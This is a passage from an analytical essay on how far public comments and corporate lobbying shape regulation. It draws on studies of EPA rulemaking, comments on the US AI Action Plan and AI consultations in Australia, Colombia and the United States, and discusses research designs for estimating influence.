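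A rule can contain hundreds of separate duties, such as deadlines, limits and reporting requirements, and a commenter may care about only one. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) therefore compared proposed and final EPA rules duty by duty. They used AI models to match about 70,000 comments on 36 sets of rules to the duties those comments addressed. The EPA revised 69% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

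That gap may not reflect influence, because controversial rules may both attract more comments and need more rewriting. The gap shrank when Fan and Yao compared duties within the same rule, and chance could explain what was left. Most revisions were to duties that no commenter had mentioned. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty also made no clear difference. The agency revised 62% of duties with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter.

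Fan and Yao also looked at heavily discussed duties that the agency had changed. Organisations outnumbered individuals on 87% of the duties where the agency had only tidied the wording, but on 57% of those where it had altered the substance. This doesn't fit the simple view that organised interests dictate the content of rules. But Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title who had sent it, and their "organisations" include charities as well as companies.

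### Two tests from AI policy

The White House's AI Action Plan drew far more comments than most AI consultations. In January 2025 an executive order called for the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI and for a plan within 180 days. The government invited comments until 15 March and published 10,068 of them. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to sort all of them by type of sender and outlook.

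Technology companies mostly wanted American leadership, light regulation and federal rules that would override state ones. Older firms that sell to businesses tended to stress responsible use, while the frontier labs and internet platforms tended to stress speed. Few companies argued for safety measures, and Anthropic was the main exception. Civil society groups put more weight on accountability, civil liberties and copyright.

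The plan that the White House published in July 2025 concentrated on faster innovation, new data centres and the export of American AI, which was much closer to what most technology companies had requested than to what civil society groups had requested. But the government had set that direction in a January executive order, before it asked for comments. Companies had weeks to read the order and good reason to present their requests as ways of carrying it out. The order may therefore have influenced the submissions more than they influenced the plan. Companies could still have influenced the order itself, or persuaded officials in private, but the comments can't show whether they did.

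The sorting of comments was also fairly rough. The "civil society" group included trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, which blurs the contrast between industry and its critics. The language model discarded 485 comments for lacking useful policy input, including one that said AI "has no place in the future of America". That comment may not be constructive, but it is an opinion about policy, and leaving out such comments makes the public look more favourable to AI than it was.

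Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how three governments handled public comments on AI:

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | National roadmap for ethical AI | Openly released AI models |
| Open for comments | June to August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Comments received | 510 | 73 | 326 |
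| Largest group | Individuals (36%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) |
| Result | Response that linked concerns to planned measures | Final roadmap, with the draft's structure and content largely intact | Report that did not show how comments had influenced it |

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers it had carefully analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the roadmap doesn't mark any changes. In the United States, the head of the agency in charge said it had "listened to concerns" but didn't explain what they were.

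Australia did better. Its government held roundtables and an online town hall, and in its published response it answered particular submissions, including ones from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous member of the public. It also set up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards for AI, which many submissions had supported in some form. Aaronson and Moreno still don't count this as responsive because they found no real change in policy. That seems a little harsh, although the group operated only until September 2024.

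Aaronson and Moreno measured how well governments documented their use of public comments, which is an imperfect guide to whether they used them. A comment can change an official's mind without the official mentioning it, and a government can credit the public with an idea it already had. In Colombia's case, though, six days left the government very little time to seriously reconsider.

### Agreement and influence

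A government may do what a company asked because the company persuaded it, because it already intended to, or because both were following the same outside experts. A company can also influence a policy without getting what it asked for. For example, a company that asks for no audits may be very happy with audits that start five years later, though this would be counted as a failure if we compared only the request with the result.

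To judge a company's influence on a rule, it helps to estimate what the agency would have done without the company's request. Suppose an agency's draft rule on AI contains 40 duties, and a company asks it to weaken ten of them. The final rule weakens six of the ten, an apparent success rate of 60%. But the agency also weakened 15 of the 30 duties the company never mentioned. If the ten were otherwise similar to those 30, the agency would have weakened about five of them anyway, so the request accounts for about one. Even that may be an overestimate, because an experienced lobbyist will pick duties the agency already doubts.

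Comparing drafts with final texts is a reasonable first step in finding out who influenced a policy. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* looks for cases in which a draft ignored a concern, activists raised it, and the final policy addressed it. Activists' pressure changed some policies but not others. The method is more convincing when the change goes against what officials were known to want, or when there is a record of the reasons, such as the California committee's note that changes to SB 53 answered opponents' concerns. But companies often speak to officials before a draft exists, and the comparison misses any influence they have at that stage because it is already in the draft.

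Random assignment would deal with many of these problems. For each of several pending AI bills, researchers could brief a random selection of legislators. Some would hear that the risk was well supported, some that it was speculative, and others both arguments. The researchers could also vary whether the speaker came from a company or a university, and then record who cosponsored each bill, proposed amendments or voted for it. Such a study could show whether a framing changes legislators' positions and whether it matters who presents it.

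Showing an effect on the law itself would be much harder, because each legislature passes only one version of a bill. Hjort and colleagues could detect a difference of 10 percentage points because each of their 2,150 municipalities made its own decision. The United States has only 50 state legislatures, and with 25 in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. There are enough cities and counties for a proper trial, which could test local rules on, say, police use of facial recognition. But local governments rarely regulate the companies that train frontier models.

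For those laws, researchers will have to reconstruct individual cases from early drafts, dated records of meetings with companies and outside experts, and officials' notes on why they changed the text. They could then check whether an official's position changed before or after a company made its argument, and whether someone else had made the same argument earlier.
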